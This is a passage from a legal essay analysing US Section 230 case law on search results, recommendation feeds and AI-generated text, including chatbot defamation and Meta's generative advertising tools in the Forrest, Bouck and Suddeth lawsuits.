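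McBride and two others sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that regulates companies selling consumer reports. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred all four of their claims. The Fourth Circuit reversed in November 2022, in an opinion by Judge Richardson.

Two of the claims did not meet the second condition for protection. The claimants alleged that the website had not given them copies of their own files and had not obtained the required assurances from employers. Richardson held that a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it imposes liability for passing information to third parties, and does so because the content is improper. A claim does not meet this condition just because the company would have had no legal duties if it had published nothing. In an earlier case, for example, Section 230 did not protect Amazon from a claim over a product that set fire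 to a buyer's house, even though the buyer had found the product through a listing on Amazon's website.

The other two claims concerned inaccurate reports and did not meet the third condition. Courts had given the public records to the website, but the website had written the summaries. If the allegations were true, the website was plausibly a content provider for the information that harmed McBride. Richardson took these facts from the complaint, so the court did not find that the reports were misleading.

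Goldman (2022), in *Fourth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Zeran and Section 230*, called the opinion "terrible" and thought it seemed to overwrite core parts of *Zeran*. This criticism has some force for the second condition, because *Zeran* barred lawsuits over editorial functions in general, while Richardson's requirement of improper content lets more claims through. But that change hardly affects defamation, which always concerns a damaging statement made to a third party. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Fourth Circuit Addresses Whether the CDA Bars Fair Credit Reporting Act Claims* concludes more modestly that sites selling background reports may still have protection against some claims, but not all.

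On the third condition, *Henderson* is easier to reconcile with the search cases than Goldman's reaction suggests. Sarah K supplied the accusation against Kimzey, the scam locksmiths supplied the false locations, and the Texas Advance Sheet supplied the ellipsis. In each case, the harmful part was there before the search engine or review site displayed it. In McBride's case, the website allegedly made an official record misleading by summarising it. The point at which the text became harmful explains these results better than whether a company altered the text or used software.

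Some cases remain hard because a summary always omits something, and an omission may be trivial or may change the meaning completely. A service could shorten a record of "charged with fraud, acquitted" to "charged with fraud", which is still literally true. Under the material contribution test, the service would have a problem if leaving out the acquittal made the entry misleading. It would have a much better defence if the official record had left out the acquittal too.

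Two recent decisions also found that a service had done too much to rely on Section 230. In July 2025 a federal judge in California denied its protection to LiveRamp, a company that allegedly compiled people's online and offline activities into dossiers for sale. A month later the Second Circuit allowed the US government's case against EZ Lynk to continue. EZ Lynk ran a kind of app store for cars, and some of the software in it disabled emission controls. The judges relied on allegations that EZ Lynk had worked with the makers of that software before the system's launch. Goldman objects that all app stores work with developers to ensure compatibility. The LiveRamp case is closer to a dispute over a search engine's own words, because LiveRamp, like PublicData.com, allegedly assembled the product itself, while EZ Lynk allegedly helped other people create unlawful material.

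### Section 230 as a defence

On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 is only a defence to liability. Until recently, lawyers and judges usually called it an immunity. The case is one of thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook, Instagram and other services are addictive and harm children. The trial judge had decided that Section 230 barred some of the claims but not others. Meta appealed without waiting for a trial, and TikTok joined it.

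American federal courts normally allow one appeal, at the end of a case. A narrow exception lets a defendant appeal early if it has a right not to stand trial at all, as some government officials do. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (FindLaw), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen explained that an appeal after trial can correct a mistaken finding of liability but can't restore a right to avoid trial. She held that Section 230 gives companies a defence against liability rather than a right to avoid trial, and therefore dismissed the appeals.

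Meta relied on clause (e)(3), under which "no cause of action may be brought" and "no liability may be imposed" contrary to the statute. It argued that the first phrase would be redundant unless it prevented lawsuits altogether. Nguyen thought that the phrase might refer to claims for an injunction, and that Congress sometimes repeats itself to be safe. She noted that Congress can explicitly spare a defendant from trial when it wants to, and cited an antitrust statute that mentions the cost and burden of a trial. She also treated the first phrase as a minor change that Congress made late in drafting.

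Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of Section 230, disputes that last point. According to Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, he maintains that Congress added the phrase deliberately to prevent litigation. He may well be right about the history, but Nguyen's conclusion doesn't depend on it, because her main argument was that a right to avoid trial must normally be explicit. The Tenth Circuit, the only other federal appeals court to have directly addressed the question, reached the same conclusion in 2016.

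The ruling does not change what Section 230 covers. EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the claimants, points out in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) that the judges avoided the merits of Meta's argument. Trial judges can also still dismiss a weak case at the start. O'Kroley, Kimzey and the locksmiths all lost on motions to dismiss, and they would probably lose the same way today.

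In the Ninth Circuit's states, which include California, a company that asks for dismissal and doesn't get it must now usually hand over evidence, and perhaps go through a trial, before an appeals court will consider its argument about Section 230. It can ask the trial judge for permission to appeal sooner, but Meta had tried that earlier in the litigation and the judge refused. The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026) reported that the appeals court also declined to pause a trial due to begin in Oakland that week.

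Masnick considers this a disaster for smaller websites, because the cost of a lawsuit can force them to remove lawful posts even if they would win. He quotes Kozinski's warning in *Roommates.com* that judges should resolve close cases in a website's favour, to spare it "death by ten thousand duck-bites". EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech to* (2026) makes much the same objection. Smaller websites do face this cost, but Masnick's title exaggerates the change. The Ninth Circuit had never held that companies could appeal immediately, and in 2023 it had dismissed an appeal of this kind without considering the exception.

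For search engines, the ruling matters most where the protection is uncertain, as with a misleadingly shortened snippet or a suggestion that no user typed. If a judge can't tell from the complaint who supplied the harmful words, the case may continue, and the claimant can then ask for records of how the system produced them. In O'Kroley's case, the preview of the Advance Sheet showed where the words came from. In a dispute over a suggestion, that evidence would probably be in Google's search logs, which a claimant can't see without a court's help.

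## Section 230 and recommendations

With recommendations, it is usually clear who wrote the words. The dispute is mostly about another condition for protection, whether the claim treats the service as the publisher of those words. In the example of the video titled "Dora Quill fraud", the man with the grudge made the accusation, but hardly anyone would have seen it if the system had not recommended it. If Quill sues the service, a judge has to decide whether her claim is about the video or the recommendation.

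Asking what caused the harm doesn't help much, because the video and the system's choice to show it were both necessary. Judges have therefore asked whether choosing posts for people is part of publishing them, and they disagree. Most of the leading cases concern violence or death rather than defamation. The claimants often call the recommendation system a defective product, hoping that a judge will not treat a claim about product design as one about publishing.

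### The majority view

Wesley Greer looked for heroin through Experience Project, a social site where users could form groups on any subject. The site recommended groups to him and emailed him when someone answered his post. He bought heroin from a dealer he met there and died because it contained fentanyl. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred his mother's claims. The court reasoned that recommendations and notifications help users communicate and are "not content in and of themselves", and it repeated this reasoning in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026).

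The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, reached a similar result that year in *Force v. Facebook*. Victims of Hamas attacks and their families alleged that Facebook's algorithms had brought Hamas's posts to people likely to be interested. The majority reasoned that arranging and distributing other people's material connects speakers with an audience, and that this is "an essential result of publishing".

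Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part. He imagined an acquaintance who reads everything an author has written, finds a second author with similar interests and phones the first to suggest they meet. Katzmann argued that nobody would call this matchmaker the publisher of the second author's books. He thought Section 230 protected Facebook when it published users' posts, but not when it analysed data about users and sent them messages based on that analysis.

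The comparison works well for features that introduce people to each other. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit applied Section 230 to the dating app Grindr, which had matched a minor with nearby adults. It is hard to see what a publisher does that resembles such matching. The comparison works less well for a feed, because Katzmann's acquaintance recommends books that others have already published, whereas a social network publishes a post largely by putting it in people's feeds.

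The Fourth Circuit gave the fullest defence of the majority view in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025). In June 2015 Dylann Roof murdered nine people, including Reverend Clementa Pinckney, at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. Pinckney's daughter alleged that Facebook had helped to radicalise Roof by showing him racist posts, and that it did so because divisive material keeps users on the site. Judge Barbara Keenan held that Section 230 barred her state-law claims. To show that the algorithm was dangerous, the daughter would have had to show that it favoured one kind of content over another, so her claims depended on what the posts said. Keenan added that newspaper editors are still publishers when they put stories on the front page to attract readers.

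The comparison isn't perfect, because newspapers don't study each reader before choosing the front page. Keenan's first argument is better because it doesn't need a comparison, and it explains why some claims about product design succeed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let a claim go ahead over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling and allegedly encouraged young people to speed. The filter's danger didn't depend on anything other users had posted.

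Judge Allison Rushing agreed with Keenan about the feed but dissented over a feature called "Groups You Should Join". She considered those words Facebook's own speech because Facebook, not a user, had written them. Keenan replied that the complaint did not allege that Roof had ever seen them, and expressed no opinion on whether Section 230 would cover the feature.

Rushing's distinction fits the statute closely because it depends on who wrote the sentence, but it may achieve little. If Facebook removed the words "you should join" and displayed the same list of groups without a heading, users would understand it the same way, and Facebook would have a much better argument for protection. The distinction also wouldn't help Quill, because the accusation would still be the uploader's even if the service put its own label, such as "Recommended for you", above the video.

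### What the Supreme Court left undecided

The US Supreme Court could have resolved this in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, died in the Islamic State attacks in Paris in 2015. Her family sued Google under an anti-terrorism law, alleging that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. Lower courts had applied Section 230 to most of the case, and the justices agreed to consider whether it covered recommendations.

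The Supreme Court did not decide in *Gonzalez v. Google* whether Section 230 protects recommendations. On the same day, it held in a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, that similar allegations did not amount to aiding a terrorist attack. The Gonzalez family's complaint was nearly identical and probably failed for the same reason, so the justices set aside the Ninth Circuit's decision and sent the case back without ruling on the lower courts' reading of Section 230. They also did not address Justice Neil Gorsuch's remark at the hearing about text written by AI.

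Lawyers sometimes read more into these cases than the courts decided. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) treats *Taamneh* as endorsing the idea that Section 230 protects a neutral "pipe". The justices did describe the algorithms as passive and indifferent to content, but they were deciding whether the companies had knowingly helped terrorists. An algorithm that is too passive to count as knowing help can still raise a question under Section 230.

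### Anderson v. TikTok

TikTok's For You Page, a feed personalised for each user, showed ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a "Blackout Challenge" video, which encouraged viewers to choke themselves on camera. She tried it and died. Her mother sued, and the trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. On 27 August 2024 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, revived much of the case.

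The judges relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court had decided eight weeks earlier. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how far large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court sent the cases about both laws back to the appeals courts because those courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority also said that a platform makes "expressive choices" when it uses its own standards to decide which posts a feed shows and in what order. The First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference, therefore applies to those choices.

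In *Anderson v. TikTok*, Judge Patty Shwartz reasoned from this that a feed is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment and so "amounts to first-party speech under § 230, too", as quoted by the privacy law blog TeachPrivacy. The mother's claims were about the feed, so Section 230 did not bar them.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because judges ask different questions under the First Amendment and Section 230. An editor who compiles an anthology expresses something by choosing the poems, but the poems she publishes are still other people's speech. Under the First Amendment, a judge asks whether the government is interfering with her choice, while under Section 230 the judge asks who provided the information for which the claim would make a service liable.

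By showing the video, the service tells viewers at most that they may find it interesting, which could well be true. The false accusation is in the title, and Quill could recover damages from the service for it only by holding the service liable as a publisher of the title, which Section 230 prevents.

The statute's history also counts against the Third Circuit's reasoning. In 1995 a New York judge held that the online service Prodigy was the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it screened and edited its bulletin boards. Congress passed Section 230 in response, as Keenan explained in *M.P.* Deciding what to leave up is as much an expressive choice as deciding what to recommend. If such choices turned users' posts into the service's own content, a service would lose its protection by moderating posts as Prodigy did. A law review article, *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After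 NetChoice*, warns of a new "moderator's dilemma" for this reason.

Other critics focus on how much the Third Circuit took from *Moody*. According to AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, the *Moody* majority examined only platforms' rights when a state forces them to carry content. Techdirt objects that the passage about feeds was not necessary to the decision, and that the Third Circuit should have paid more attention to the justices' silence in *Gonzalez*. Another problem, which Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised in *Moody*, is that the majority did not decide whether an algorithm expresses anything if it simply gives users whatever will keep them watching. TikTok's feed may partly work that way.

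Goldman strongly criticizes the decision in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*. A critic quoted in MediaPost's *Court Narrows Section 230, Revives Suit Against TikTok Over Algorithms* makes the same criticism more carefully, arguing that every large service curates posts with algorithms, so this reasoning would leave no third-party content to protect. The opinion is somewhat narrower than that, because the judges suggested in a footnote that TikTok might have looked more like a store of other people's videos if Nylah had found the video with its search function. Ordinary search results may therefore keep their protection even in the Third Circuit, since the user asked for something.

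The mother may still have deserved to win. An adult may scroll past a video that is lethal to a ten-year-old, and the mother alleged that TikTok knew about the challenge. A company that selects such a video for a child has arguably been careless in its own right. McBrien (2024), writing for the privacy group EPIC in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, takes roughly this view, accepting the court's result but not its reasoning. Keenan's argument is still an obstacle, since the choice was careless only because of what the video showed.

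In a separate opinion, Judge Paul Matey would have restored the old distinction between publishers and distributors, so that Section 230 would not protect a company that knowingly distributes harmful material. That reading would matter a great deal in defamation cases, because a complaint from Quill could then help show that the company knew about the material. It also contradicts *Zeran*, which most federal appeals courts follow.

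### Rankings as free speech

Search engines relied on the First Amendment long before *Moody*. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), an advertising business alleged that Google had deliberately lowered the scores that determined how prominently its sites appeared. A federal trial judge in Oklahoma dismissed the claim, reasoning that each score was an opinion about a website's significance, which nobody could prove false. She held that the First Amendment protected the scores even if Google had acted maliciously.

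In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), New York residents who wrote about democracy in China sued a Chinese search engine for leaving their work out of its American results, allegedly to suit the Chinese government. Jesse Furman, a federal trial judge in New York, dismissed their claim. He compared the search engine to a newspaper editor, who may favour some political views over others. The government may not order such an editor to be neutral, he reasoned.

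These rulings seem to put search engines in an awkward position, because some courts treat search results as the search engine's own opinion while others treat them as other people's pages. Justice Gordon noticed much the same tension in *Defteros*.

Legally, though, a company can usually defend its selection as its own and still say that others wrote the content. A newspaper editor could likewise defend her choice of letters and point out that readers wrote them. Search King complained about its position in Google's results, and the writers who sued in *Zhang* complained that Baidu's results left them out. Nothing on a web page had harmed them, so Google and Baidu were defending only their own choices. By contrast, O'Kroley, whose name appeared in a snippet next to someone else's indecency case, complained about the words in the results.

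A company that defends a sentence as its own opinion can't also claim that somebody else provided it. Proving that the sentence is its own speech may not help the company much, because the First Amendment protects false statements of fact less than opinions. "This page is the third most relevant" is an opinion under *Search King*, but "Dora Quill was convicted of fraud in 2019" is a statement of fact.

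### The Buffalo lawsuits

New York's courts have considered both defences together. In May 2022 a gunman murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo. Survivors and relatives sued Meta, Google, Reddit and other companies, alleging that addictive design and recommendations of racist material had radicalised the gunman. The trial judge refused to dismiss the claims, but the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, dismissed them by three votes to two in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025).

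The majority held that using an algorithm does not stop a platform from being a publisher of other people's content, which was enough to decide the case under Section 230. According to Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025), the majority added that the First Amendment also protected the recommendations. Casemine's commentary *Patterson v. Meta* quotes the majority's description of this as "Heads I win, Tails you lose". Section 230 protects the platform if the feed is other people's content, and the First Amendment protects it if the Third Circuit is right that the feed is the platform's own speech.

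That works fairly well for racist propaganda, since most of it is lawful in the United States. It wouldn't work for defamation. A newspaper article is the newspaper's own speech, but the newspaper must still pay damages for a false accusation if the claimant proves fault. A platform that lost Section 230 in a defamation case would keep the constitutional rules on fault and opinion, but it would no longer have a complete defence.

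New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld the dismissal by four votes to three on 23 November 2026, for a different reason. Peltz (2026) reported in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* that the majority found the murders were not a natural and foreseeable consequence of how Meta, Google and Reddit had designed their platforms. On that view, it did not matter whether Section 230 covered recommendations. The court also rejected the claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan because the complaints identified no addictive features of those services.

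The opinion settles little. Goldman (2026) notes in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* that it has six paragraphs and no named author, and speculates that the long dissent was originally the majority opinion. Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote decided the case, agreed with the dissenters that the relatives had properly alleged addictive design. She also doubted that the court's older test for Section 230, which protects "traditional editorial functions", helps much in classifying what modern platforms do. A footnote limits the ruling to cases where the addictive features allegedly harmed someone other than the claimant.

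The Knight Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University, had suggested a compromise in a brief described in its *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Section 230 would protect recommendations unless the platform materially contributes to the alleged illegality in some way beyond amplifying speech. This applies the test from *Roommates.com* to feeds. It would clearly protect the platform in Quill's case, because showing the video to more people doesn't make the title any more false. The result for Nylah Anderson's mother is less clear, because selecting a child as the audience might be mere amplification or might be part of what made TikTok's conduct wrongful.

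### The split in 2026

The Ninth Circuit returned to the subject on 28 April 2026 in *Doe 1 v. Meta*. Members of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, sought at least $150 billion from Meta. They alleged that Facebook's algorithm had spread hatred against them because angry posts draw more reactions than harmless ones, and that these likes and comments encouraged users to write more such posts. Judge Ryan Nelson gave the example of a user who posts a recipe for Rohingya fish curry and a conspiracy theory about the Rohingya, and finds that the conspiracy theory gets far more attention.

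The claimants cited *Moody* and argued that the algorithm was Meta's own message. The panel followed *Dyroff* and held that Section 230 barred the claims. It also found that Meta had not helped to develop the posts, because the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya content the same as anything else that people reacted to.

All three judges criticised the law they had just applied. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, thought a service making recommendations was closer to "a direct marketer, matchmaker, or recruiter" than to a publisher. She agreed with *Anderson* and urged the full court to reconsider its precedents. Nelson also wanted the full court to reconsider them, but in a case about a modern, personalised feed, because he considered Facebook's 2009 algorithm too primitive. Berzon replied that the complaint did allege personalisation, and that even a generic algorithm was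 no closer to traditional publishing.

Nelson also conceded that whether a feed is speech under the First Amendment "is distinct from" whether it is first-party content under Section 230, and that neither his court nor the Supreme Court had reconciled the two. *Anderson* doesn't reconcile them either, and agreeing with its result doesn't fill that gap. Berzon's argument about the ordinary meaning of "publisher" is stronger because it doesn't depend on *Moody*. Still, *Moody* makes it harder to maintain, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Dyroff*, that a recommendation has no content of its own.

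By June, the claimants had asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and Meta was opposing the request (Law360, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). The Supreme Court refused to hear the appeal in *M.P.* in October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting*, 2025), and TikTok abandoned its own appeal in *Anderson* (Goldman, *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)*). So a claim over a feed may survive in federal court in Philadelphia but fail in San Francisco, New York or Richmond.

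Some claims in trial courts fall between objecting to a user's post and objecting to the platform's choice to recommend it. In Los Angeles, a young woman won a verdict against Meta and Google for harm to her mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reported in June that Meta had asked the judge to overturn it, arguing that she was addicted to what other people had posted, not to the platforms.

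## Does Section 230 cover text the system generated?

In the recommended video about Dora Quill, the uploader made the accusation. If a chatbot tells a recruiter that she was convicted of fraud in 2019, there may be nobody else who made the claim. The question is then whether the answer can meet the third condition for protection under Section 230, that somebody else provided the information. No American court appears to have decided this for a chatbot's answer or an AI Overview. *Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, 2026) found in February that no court had explicitly extended the protection to generated output, and in August Crowell & Moring still described the issue as new for the courts. The closest rulings concern advertisements that Meta's AI allegedly helped scammers write.

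### The arguments against coverage

The main argument against protection comes from the statute, which does not protect a service for information that it was even partly responsible for creating. The company trained and runs the model that composes the answer, so it is hard to see how the company could have no part in creating it.

At the *Gonzalez* hearing in February 2023, Justice Gorsuch observed that AI can now write poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content. He assumed that Section 230 would not protect the result. Lawyers often cite the remark, but it has no legal force. He made it while introducing a question about recommendations, and he asked everyone only to assume it was right.

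The two legislators who wrote Section 230 were more definite. Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman, told the Washington Post in 2023 that a service is immune only if it did not contribute to creating the content. When someone challenges what ChatGPT has created, he added, "Section 230 will not be a defense" (quoted in Brown, 2026, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*). Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, took the same view that year. Judges don't have to follow what legislators say about a law decades later, and often they shouldn't. But Cox and Wyden generally favour a broad reading of Section 230 and had supported Google in *Gonzalez*, so their view of chatbots is not part of a campaign to narrow the statute.

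In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), the law professor Eugene Volokh makes a different argument, that immunity for AI libel would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". When Section 230 protects a website, the victim can still sue whoever wrote the post, if the author can be found. But if an AI system invents a criminal conviction, there is no author to sue except the company.

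### The arguments for coverage

Gorsuch took his four verbs from the statute, and they provide the best textual argument that Section 230 does cover generated text. The services it protects include providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or "reorganize, or translate" it. A summary of a web page is a digest in the ordinary sense, and a translation consists entirely of words that the original author didn't write. Congress can hardly have meant that a service always loses its protection by performing functions the statute lists.

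This definition only identifies which companies can claim the protection, not whose information is at issue. That doesn't fully answer the argument for protection, because the definition's list would be rather pointless if every digest and translation were unprotected. But the list gives much less support to protecting a conviction the system invented, because a summary that contains something missing from the original isn't a digest of it.

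Companies could also argue that a model only "remixes" what other people wrote, in its training data or in the pages it has found. Volokh replies, and Baughman agrees, that people also build their sentences from words and patterns they have come across, and this has never excused a libel. Baughman would reject the remix argument wherever a claimant can prove that the false information did not exist in any form before the chatbot produced it. Nobody could realistically prove that about a very large body of training data. But a claimant shouldn't need to, because Section 230 is a defence and the company has to establish that somebody else provided the information.

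Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, argue that generative tools are neutral because their output depends on what the user enters and they work the same way whether the user's purpose is lawful or not. American judges have protected neutral tools for years, so on this view they should protect generative ones too.

"Neutral" has two meanings here. The comments box on Roommates.com was neutral about what people used it for, and it also left the writing to them. A chatbot is neutral only in the first sense, because when the recruiter enters Quill's name and a question, the system writes the part about a conviction. Goldman, who usually sides with the companies on Section 230, complains that the *Roommates.com* opinion used the phrase "neutral tools" five times without defining it, and he doubts that any tool is neutral.

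Snippet cases give the companies a precedent, but not a very broad one. Sutton protected Google in *O'Kroley* because the harmful juxtaposition of text was already in the source's preview. In *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025), Fordham law professor Chinmayi Sharma says that immunity often survives when AI is "extractive" and pulls out quotes or snippets, but that a chatbot's personalised answers look much more like "authored speech".

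Finally, Brown asks whether the chatbot itself could be the other content provider. The argument for this is that its developer can't predict every response. But the statute defines a content provider as a "person or entity", and a program owned by a company is legally neither. Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, adds that chatbots are tightly controlled and reflect their developers' intentions, so developers are at least partial creators of the output. That may overstate their control, since no developer intends the model to invent criminal convictions. But the statute doesn't require intention, and partial responsibility is enough to make a developer a content provider.

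### From exact quotation to pure invention

Under the material contribution test, whether Section 230 covers generated text depends on what the system did with its sources, though both sides tend to discuss such text as if it were all the same. Five versions of an answer about Dora Quill show where the result changes.

In the first, a blog falsely states that a court convicted her of fraud, and the system reproduces that sentence in quotation marks with a link. The blogger supplied the entire falsehood. This is very close to a snippet, and the company should be protected even if Quill complains and the quotation stays up. The quotation must be real, though. Models sometimes put quotation marks around words that the supposed source never wrote, and no one else provided those words.

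In the second version, the blog describes the imaginary trial over several pages, and the system faithfully reduces this to "According to a blog, a court convicted Quill of fraud in 2019." Whether Section 230 covers the summary then depends on whether "information" means the words, which the system created, or the accusation, which the blogger provided. The material contribution test favours the second reading, because the summary is false only where the blog was false. Courts have also protected Yelp's average star ratings and Google's map pins, which presented somebody else's information in a new form.

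Section 230 therefore likely protects a faithful summary. However, the law firm Crowell & Moring warns companies that a summary of users' reviews "may be considered new content", and no appeals court has ruled on such a summary written by a language model. Leaving out an attribution such as "according to a blog" would probably matter less than in Germany, because under *Jones* a service does not become the developer of an accusation by endorsing it.

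The third version starts from a newspaper report that a former client has accused Quill of fraud and that the police found nothing to support the accusation. The system answers, "Quill defrauded a former client." It has added almost nothing, but by dropping the qualifications it has turned a report of a dispute into a statement of guilt. Section 230 probably doesn't protect this answer. Kozinski's example of the deleted "not" and the ruling in *Henderson* both suggest this, though a judge would have to compare the two texts closely.

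The fourth involves two women called Dora Quill. One is the accountant, whose professional body lists her accurately, and the other was convicted of fraud in another city, which a local paper reported accurately. The system merges them. Neither source provided the false information, which is the connection between the two women. A company might cite the map pins, but there the scammers had at least supplied a false location, and Garland's footnote leaves room for a different result here. The ruling against LiveRamp also supports a different result. Goldman quotes the judge as finding that the company was partly responsible for creating its dossiers because they contained more than what users had contributed. That case is only a partial parallel, since nobody in it complained of mistaken identity.

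In the fifth version, no source mentions fraud, and the system makes up the conviction. Baughman's real example is *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, in which a Minnesota solar company alleges that an AI Overview told potential customers that the state's attorney general had sued it for deceptive practices. The company says the sources Google listed did not contain the accusation. On those facts, a court would barely need the material contribution test, because no other provider supplied the accusation. In the locksmith case, Garland had already rejected the idea of immunity for invented addresses.

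Section 230 probably covers a faithful summary but not one that drops the source's qualification. This approach also mostly resolves Volokh's worry about recourse, because a company that wants the protection has to identify whoever first published the accusation, and Quill can then sue that person.

The result can depend on what the user typed. If a user asks for a post stating that Quill is a fraudster, the company has a fairly good argument that it only put his claim into sentences. But if the system adds that she was convicted in 2019 and banned from practising, those details didn't come from the user. Goldman has suggested that the law could end up treating the user and the model as "some kind of co-creators", a status with no clear precedent. The rulings on scam advertisements are about this kind of collaboration.

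### Forrest v. Meta

Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, learned in 2019 that Facebook advertisements were using his name and face to promote cryptocurrency and other fraudulent investments. He contacted the company several times and wrote an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg before suing. A California state court dismissed his complaint in 2022, mainly under Section 230. He amended it, and Meta moved the case to federal court. On 17 June 2024, Judge Pitts of that court let part of the case continue. Midpage's *Andrew Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists misuse of his likeness and negligence among the surviving claims.

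Forrest alleged that the scammers supplied only basic material and that Meta's software determined what the finished advertisements looked like. The software allegedly mixed and matched images, video and text, and used generative AI to steer each advertisement towards versions the audience was more likely to respond to. Pitts conceded that Forrest did "not clearly allege how Meta's ad tools work". But Meta had to show that there could be no dispute about who had provided the advertisements, and it had not.

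Goldman, in *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*, thinks a stricter judge would have made Forrest specify what Meta had added. He compares the allegations to those in *Goddard v. Google*, from 15 years earlier, where Section 230 protected Google even though it had allegedly made suggestions to fraudulent advertisers. His criticism of the pleading is fair, but the comparison is less convincing for the generative tools, because an advertiser could reject a suggestion, whereas Forrest alleged that Meta's software determined the final result.

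### Bouck and Suddeth

Two years later another judge of the same court, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg, issued rulings in two very similar lawsuits against Meta, both on 24 March 2026. In each, scammers had used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to draw people into WhatsApp groups, where they talked up a Chinese penny stock before it collapsed. Seeborg refused Meta Section 230 protection in *Bouck v. Meta* and granted it for most claims in *Suddeth v. Meta*.

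The claimants in *Bouck* had lost money on shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, a post on Tushnet's blog, describes one advertisement in which Savita Subramanian, a well-known Bank of America strategist, apparently promoted free training with "95% accuracy" and daily returns of 30 to 40%. The claimants alleged that the scammers had used three of Meta's tools. Flexible Format chose images, layout and placement. Dynamic Creative recombined the pictures, text and sound an advertiser had uploaded. Advantage+ Creative used generative AI to write new text and alter images. The Subramanian advertisements allegedly had at least 86 variations.

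Meta argued that these tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied all the offensive content. Seeborg responded by citing a Reuters journalist's experiment, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces from his opinion. The journalist had asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement about making 10% weekly returns. The tool produced one and added new lines, including one that offered people tired of living paycheck to paycheck a steady weekly income "with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such language without inspiration from scammers, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". He found it plausible that the same thing had happened in this case.

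In *Suddeth*, the claimants were financial advisers whom the scammers had impersonated. John Suddeth found his name, photograph and made-up quotations in advertisements that led to tips about Pheton Holdings, a healthcare company whose shares lost about 90% of their value within minutes on 29 July 2025. His lawyers argued that Meta had "developed" the advertisements by amplifying them with its targeting systems. In his *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026), Seeborg treated this as the argument that had failed in *Dyroff* and in the Grindr case, since only the scammers had chosen to use the advisers' identities and invent their endorsements. The few claims that Section 230 did not bar failed for other reasons.

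The two cases are close to a controlled comparison, since the judge, the date, the defendant and the type of fraud were the same. But the lawyers alleged different things, and nobody established that Meta's AI had written the advertisements in *Bouck*, or that it had not touched the ones with Suddeth's photograph. Seeborg gave the advisers 21 days to amend their complaint, presumably because they might be able to allege more.

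The two groups also had different complaints. The investors objected to false promises, which a text generator can easily add to, while the advisers objected mainly to the use of their names and faces. If the tool had added a line about a proven system to the advertisement impersonating Suddeth, it would have made the promise worse without contributing much to the false endorsement. Alleging that Meta's AI had written part of the text might therefore not have been enough to get him past Section 230, although Forrest, whom scammers had also impersonated, did get past it with something similar.

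The reasoning in *Bouck* also has a weakness. The journalist's prompt already promised an absurd return of 10% a week, and much of what the tool wrote only restated that promise more attractively. McKeown's ruling on Yelp suggests that a judge should ask whether the addition made the message more harmful. "Proven system" arguably did, because it asserts a track record that the prompt did not mention. Seeborg didn't go through the lines in this way, and at that stage of the case he didn't have to. Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* offers a broad reading of the decision, on which Section 230 protects a model's output only when it repeats its index or the user's input verbatim. That would remove the protection from faithful summaries. A narrower reading, closer to Seeborg's own wording, is that Meta lost because its tool had allegedly written some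 of the *false* statements.

Baran and colleagues object that the judge went further than necessary. He could have held that Meta contributed materially to the scammers' advertisements, as Pitts had, without calling the language Meta's creation. The distinction makes no difference under Section 230, but it may matter when a court decides whether Meta is liable. Someone who helps with another's false advertising is usually liable only if he knew about it, while its creator can be liable without knowing.

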